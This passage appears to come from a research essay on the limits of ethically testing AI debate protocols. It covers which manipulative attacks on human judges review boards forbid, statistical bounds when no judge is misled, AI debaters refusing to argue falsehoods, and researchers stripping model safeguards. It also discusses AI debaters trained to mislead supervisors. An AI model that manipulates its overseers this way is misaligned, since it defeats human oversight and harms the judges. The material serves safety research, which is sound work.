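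An experimenter could give judges some of the missing conviction and personal stake. Judges in the theft study could read half the story, name a suspect and write down their reasons before the debate begins, so that they have an opinion of their own to defend. The experimenter could also offer £20 for a correct verdict instead of 50 cents. These changes would not reproduce years of political argument or worry about one's own health, but they would cost little and leave nobody with a false belief about the world.

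The obscure technologies that Carro and colleagues used are another compromise. People can be wrong about supersonic aircraft before the experiment starts, so researchers can see whether a debate corrects a mistake or deepens it. Someone who leaves still believing that no supersonic airliner ever flew is unlikely to suffer. But most judges don't care much about the answer, so the stakes are hardly higher than in a detective story. Obscure subjects also aren't always harmless. One question was whether mirror life raises safety concerns, and public opinion on that could one day affect policy.

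Researchers could also use only AI judges for the most harmful subjects, as Rahman and colleagues did with climate change. Psychologists must show that no honest alternative would work before they deceive participants, so a review board might ask why researchers don't always use AI judges. They don't because AI judges are still poor substitutes for people. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges and had it judge the same sessions. It reached the same verdict as the person 64.7% of the time in consultancy and 66.1% in debate, compared with about 50% for guessing.

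When a model replaces human judges, the choice of model can also change the result. Carro and colleagues found that debate improved human judgement, but of the five commercial models they tested without giving them prior beliefs, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. One small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, so a researcher who had used only that model would have concluded that debate badly misleads judges.

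## What the limits rule out and what a permitted test can show

Nobody in these experiments spent weeks with an adviser who was lying to them, and no debater had read a judge's private messages. An AI system trained to win verdicts could have both advantages, and a worst-case guarantee would have to hold even then. Researchers can't determine whether it would by going a little further than the recent studies did, because a review board ought to refuse many of the attacks still to be tried.

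### Six tests that are hard or impossible to run

| Test | Who would forbid it | Main reason | Milder version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falsely assuring judges that the debaters are honest | Economists, and supporters of the consent-based view unless the judges have agreed to be misled | The experimenter lies, and judges can't refuse what they don't know about | Giving a general warning |
| Spreading harmful falsehoods about health or elections | All three | Judges may act on the falsehood, or repeat it, before anyone corrects it | Using invented products, or mild claims with a quick correction |
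| Exploiting a judge's private weaknesses | All three, if distress is likely | The attack may hurt the judge and invade their privacy | Tailoring arguments to a questionnaire the judge has filled in |
| Attacking vulnerable judges, such as people in a mental health crisis | All three, if the attack could harm them | They are easier to hurt and may not be able to give meaningful consent | Recruiting healthy adults |
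| Putting pressure on one person for weeks | All three | The pressure may weaken the judge's ability to leave | Holding several short sessions |
| Optimising attacks on people until they fail | All three, on a harmful subject | The search succeeds only by misleading more people | Searching with a fictional subject |

The three positions disagree about false assurances. They also disagree about silence, which only supporters of the consent-based view would forbid. All three rule out the other five tests because of the harm involved, not the deception. The economists' rule against lying wouldn't prevent these tests by itself, since an experimenter can tell a judge everything about a study and still hurt them, but economists also need approval from review boards. If economists and supporters of the consent-based view dropped their objections to lying, researchers would gain only one of the six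 tests.

The largest study to test AI manipulation on topics like these avoided real harm by using invented food supplements and investment funds. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) describe nine Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. They call it "not defensible" to cause people real harm in an experiment. Other researchers have shown people false claims about vaccines and corrected them within minutes, so real topics aren't always ruled out. But nobody could defend persuading a patient to give up chemotherapy, or telling voters the wrong election date and correcting it after the polls had closed.

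Exploiting a judge's private weaknesses is a problem even when the case being debated is fictional. Suppose a judge's old social-media posts reveal that his father, a caretaker, went to prison for a theft he hadn't committed. A debater accusing the niece could remind this judge how quickly people blame the servants. The judge might have agreed to let the debater use his answers to a personality questionnaire, but it is much harder for him to agree to the use of a weakness he has never noticed. Nobody knows how much researchers miss by avoiding such attacks. Akbulut and colleagues cite one study in which tailored messages were significantly more persuasive and another in which tailoring made little difference, and they leave highly personalised attacks on vulnerable people to future work.

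Excluding vulnerable people probably matters a good deal, because even ordinary adults vary widely in how easily their beliefs can be moved. Costello and colleagues estimated how much each participant's belief in a conspiracy theory would differ depending on whether a model argued for it or against it. The difference was 17.5 points out of 100 for the quarter of participants who were hardest to move and 39.1 points for the quarter who were easiest. Someone in a psychotic episode might be even easier to move, but no study of healthy adults can show by how much.

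Those participants sent only four or five messages on average. A person who talks to a chatbot every evening for a month may come to depend on it and then believe things they would have questioned on the first day. Even if they agreed to the month in advance and could leave at any time, the attack would work partly by making them reluctant to leave, so the right to leave would protect them less as the risk to them grew.

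Researchers could optimise attacks by testing them on people if the subject were harmless. Testing 1,000 speeches against the niece on 20 people each would require 20,000 judges and cost $90,000 before bonuses, at the $4.50 per judge that Liu and colleagues paid. A large AI company could afford that. With a false claim about chemotherapy, though, researchers would learn how to improve the attack from patients who had believed an earlier version, and they would have the most reason to continue when the attack was doing the most damage.

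### When the model won't argue for the falsehood

A permitted test may also contain only weak attacks because the AI debater refuses to make strong ones. In 2024, researchers at New York University ran debates and consultancies in which people who couldn't program judged what a short piece of code would produce. In the second of two pilots, each with five judges, they used Claude 3 Opus. It refused to help if its instructions hinted at lying, so they had to remove every explicit request to mislead the judge.

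Models that did argue for a wrong answer often did it badly. In the first pilot, which used a different model, one piece of code counted how many sentences in the text "Hello world" began with the word "I". The adviser defending the wrong answer, 1, claimed that the text met the condition in some abstract, metaphorical sense, which did not impress the judge. Another debater admitted that its own answer was implausible. The researchers then gave the dishonest debater a doctored record of each step the code had taken. This helped only slightly, and they dropped the project in that form.

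Judges did so well in consultancy that the researchers thought the test was invalid, because it lacked the persuasive liar it was supposed to contain. They didn't conclude that the judges were good at spotting lies. Other experiments can use the same check, because if an adviser whom nobody contradicts can't mislead anyone, a debate on the same questions can't show that the honest debater protected the judges.

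Newer models differ widely in how often they follow instructions to mislead people. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21.4% of the conversations where researchers had told it to, compared with 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, 94% for Grok 4 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. A researcher who had used only GPT-5.2 and had not read the transcripts might have wrongly concluded that Americans were hard to mislead, when the model had usually not tried to mislead them.

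Occasional refusals are easier to miss. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of conversations, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. The average rise across all conversations was 4.6 points, so the rise where the model did as instructed must have been between seven and eight points. A model that complies may still argue less well than it could. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) found that debaters were more persuasive when defending positions that matched their prior beliefs, although the questions had no established right answers.

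Researchers can avoid refusals by removing a model's safeguards, as Costello and colleagues did in their first study, or by having people write the attacks. Either way, they should report how many of the speeches tried to mislead, because a result such as "only 5% of judges named the niece" means very little if half of her accusers had conceded that she was innocent.

### When no judge falls for the attack

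Suppose the attack is a serious one and none of the judges believes it. If the attack would mislead a share p of all such people, the chance that it misleads none of n judges is (1 − p)^n, provided that the judges decide independently. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With any higher failure rate, a perfect result would happen less than one time in 20.

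| Judges tested, with none misled | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Each of the New York pilots used five judges, so even if all five answered correctly, the attack could still mislead almost half of its readers.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a small trial finds no side effects. For samples larger than about 30, they often use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper bound at 3/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* presents a formula that also works for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, for example, the bound for 300 judges is 1.5% instead of 1%.

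The formula is easy to misuse. Five people who each judge 60 debates give 300 verdicts, but those verdicts aren't independent, because someone who sees through jargon once will probably do so again. The bound can also mislead when judges are spread over several attacks. If 300 judges read ten attacks, with 30 judges for each, and nobody is misled, the bound of 1% applies to the average attack, and one of the ten could still mislead 9.5% of readers.

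Even a 1% failure rate may be too high if an AI system can keep trying. A supervisor who reads 100 misleading arguments, each with an independent 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of believing at least one of them.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects, and how many patients they followed for how long, before interpreting a report that there were none. Readers of judge experiments should also ask how strong the attack was and who the judges were. If none of 300 people on Prolific were fooled by a jargon-filled speech about a stolen watch, the bound of 1% holds for that speech and for people like them. It doesn't apply to a tired nurse reading a false claim about a drug, or to the same 300 people reading a more persuasive speech.

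### Leaving out the strongest attacks

In the invented example below, a researcher wants to know how easily an AI adviser could convince people that a dangerous medicine is safe. A review board allows eight of the ten possible attacks.

| Attack | Judges misled (invented figures) | Does the board allow it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Padding | 2% | Yes |
| Jargon | 3% | Yes |
| A misleading graph | 4% | Yes |
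| Quotations out of context | 5% | Yes |
| An irrelevant comparison | 6% | Yes |
| Repetition | 8% | Yes |
| Flattery | 10% | Yes |
| False urgency | 12% | Yes |
| Fears drawn from the judge's medical records | 35% | No |
| A month of friendly conversation beforehand | 60% | No |

The worst result the researcher can find is 12%, but the true worst case is 60%. The researcher also underestimates the average, at about 6% instead of 14.5%. Recruiting more judges wouldn't help, because even perfect measurements of all eight permitted attacks would underestimate the worst case by a factor of five.

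Boards ban harmful attacks, and a false claim about a medicine does harm when people believe it. The rules are therefore likely to remove some of the attacks that matter most to a worst-case guarantee. If the board had instead banned two attacks at random, there would have been an 80% chance that the strongest attack was still allowed.

How unpleasant an attack looks is a poor guide to how well it works. Akbulut and colleagues told the model to use tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt in some experiments, and in others gave it a hidden goal without telling it to manipulate anyone. In the conversations about public policy, the model used these tactics in 30.3% of its responses when told to and 8.8% when not, but it changed people's beliefs about equally often in both cases. People were slightly less likely to change their minds in conversations containing appeals to fear or guilt. This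 is only a correlation, but it suggests that a board that banned every frightening argument would also ban some that don't work.

Stopping a study when harm appears causes a similar problem. Suppose a researcher tests one false claim about a medicine and has promised to stop as soon as three judges believe it. If the claim misleads 30% of people, the study will end after ten judges on average. When a study does end after ten, the share of people the claim misleads could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 60%. If the claim misleads 60% of people, the study will end after only five judges on average. The stopping rule protects the judges, but it means the researcher collects the least evidence about the most dangerous attacks.

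### Ways to recover some of the loss

Researchers who screen attacks on language models acting as judges before trying them on people, as Liu and colleagues did, can discard thousands of weak arguments without misleading anyone. But they have to assume that what persuades a model also persuades a person, and the evidence for this is poor.

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested the assumption on posts from r/changemyview, where people mark the replies that changed their view. They paired each of 3,016 successful replies with an unsuccessful reply to the same post and asked eight models to predict whether each reply would succeed. The models were wrong about 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. GLM-4.7 missed about 62% of the replies that had changed someone's mind. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed only 16%, but it predicted success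 for about 80% of all replies, so it would have done little to shorten a list of attacks.

Using several models helps less than one might hope, because the eight models agreed with one another considerably more than with people. They also underweighted emotional appeals, so screening with them might discard attacks that work on people's feelings.

Models also tend to know more than the people they replace. Carro and colleagues tested five commercial models without giving them prior beliefs. Before reading any debate, these models chose the right statement 85% to 93% of the time, compared with 41% for the human judges in the main debate condition. A model that already knows supersonic airliners existed is unlikely to believe an argument that they didn't, even one that would fool someone who had never heard of them. Researchers could partly correct for this by asking people what they believe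 and giving the models those answers. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), simulated changes of mind differed significantly from those of real participants unless the models had realistic starting opinions.

Screening is therefore a reasonable way to find promising attacks but a bad way to rule attacks out, because people test only the ones that pass.

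Researchers can go further when the judges are professionals who know that advisers will lie to them and have accepted this as part of a paid job. A cancer specialist who hears a false argument against chemotherapy is very unlikely to stop using it. But the knowledge that keeps the specialist safe, which patients lack, also makes the argument less likely to succeed. An argument that fools the specialist would probably fool patients too, but the researcher learns little about patients from one that fails.

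Professional judges may be a good match for the supervisors in a real debate system, who would also be paid and informed. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered subjects in which the freelancers weren't experts, such as contract law and surgery. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question and could check it online. After checking, they were more confident in the model's answers, even when those were wrong. The wrong answers were ordinary mistakes rather than deliberate attacks, so the study doesn't measure how well people resist a liar. But it shows that researchers can find a serious weakness in committed judges without setting out to mislead anyone.

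If the judges work for the company that built the AI system, they may not feel free to refuse. Outside freelancers with other clients would be a safer choice.

A researcher can start with a weak attack and increase its strength in steps, as doctors do with doses of a new drug. Suppose five versions of an attack would mislead 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70% of judges. The researcher tries each version in turn, weakest first, on 20 new judges and stops if six or more believe the falsehood. The study will most likely end at the fourth version, after misleading about eight of the 20, and nobody will read the fifth, which would have misled about 14. The researcher learns that the fourth version misleads many judges, but not that the fifth would mislead most of them.

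This protects judges only if harm increases gradually and shows quickly. A small change in wording might make an attack much more effective, and 20 people would then see the dangerous version without warning from earlier results. Harm may also appear late, so the researcher should wait for the follow-up survey before taking the next step. A study with five steps and a month between them would take almost half a year.

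Researchers can replace a dangerous subject with an invented one. Akbulut and colleagues wanted to study decisions about health without persuading anyone to take a real pill. They described two imaginary supplements, one more effective and the other with less risk of side effects, and a model argued for one of them. Participants could then give up part of their bonus for what they thought was a trial supply. They had more at stake than they would with a detective story, but there was no real product that could harm them.

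A stand-in is useful only if people respond to it as they would to the real thing, and here the results differed even between stand-ins. Compared with written information, the model was very effective at changing decisions about investment funds, but much less effective with supplements. The researchers suspect that its safety training made it duller and more repetitive on health, so refusal may be part of the explanation. Results in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Since results for an invented fund didn't carry over to an invented supplement, one should be cautious about applying either to a real medicine.

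To use these stand-ins, the experimenters also had to lie. They told participants they were testing a new health or investment service. In the public-policy experiments, they invented non-profit organisations for people to donate to, and forbade participants to leave the browser window so they couldn't look the organisations up. All participants later watched a video explaining the truth and had to pass a quiz on it. Many psychologists would accept that arrangement, but economists would not. An openly fictional theft avoids the lie, though the judge then has less reason to care about the answer.

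### What a failure proves, and what a perfect score doesn't

If an AI company used all four methods and found that none of its supervisors was misled, a sceptic would say it still couldn't claim that nobody can mislead them, because it had tested only the attacks it was allowed to test. The test provides no evidence about arguments built on private records or a month of false friendship. On this view, experiments with people can't support a worst-case claim, however many judges take part.

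It would be wrong to treat the experiments as useless for that reason, since a failure can be very informative.

 

If 12 of 30 informed judges name the niece after reading a permitted speech, we can be 95% confident that the speech misleads at least a quarter of such people. Including the forbidden attacks could raise the worst-case failure rate but never lower it, so a researcher who respects the ethical limits can still show that judges are unsafe.

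The judges' failure has to be genuine, and some apparent failures are due to chance. If researchers try 1,000 equally weak speeches on five judges each, and judges make mistakes 10% of the time whatever they read, about nine speeches will appear to mislead at least three of their five judges. Researchers should therefore retest those speeches on new people. They should also check that the judges were trying.

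The company's one good reply to the sceptic is to limit what its debaters can do. If a debater never learns who the judge is, it can't use the judge's medical records. If a different supervisor reads each debate, no debater can spend a month winning one person's trust. Capping the length of debates would remove some of the remaining attacks. The forbidden tests would then matter less, because the company would be claiming only that its supervisors can resist short arguments from a stranger, and researchers can ethically test many of those. The company would still need to show that a debater can't get round the restrictions, but its engineers can test that without misleading anyone.
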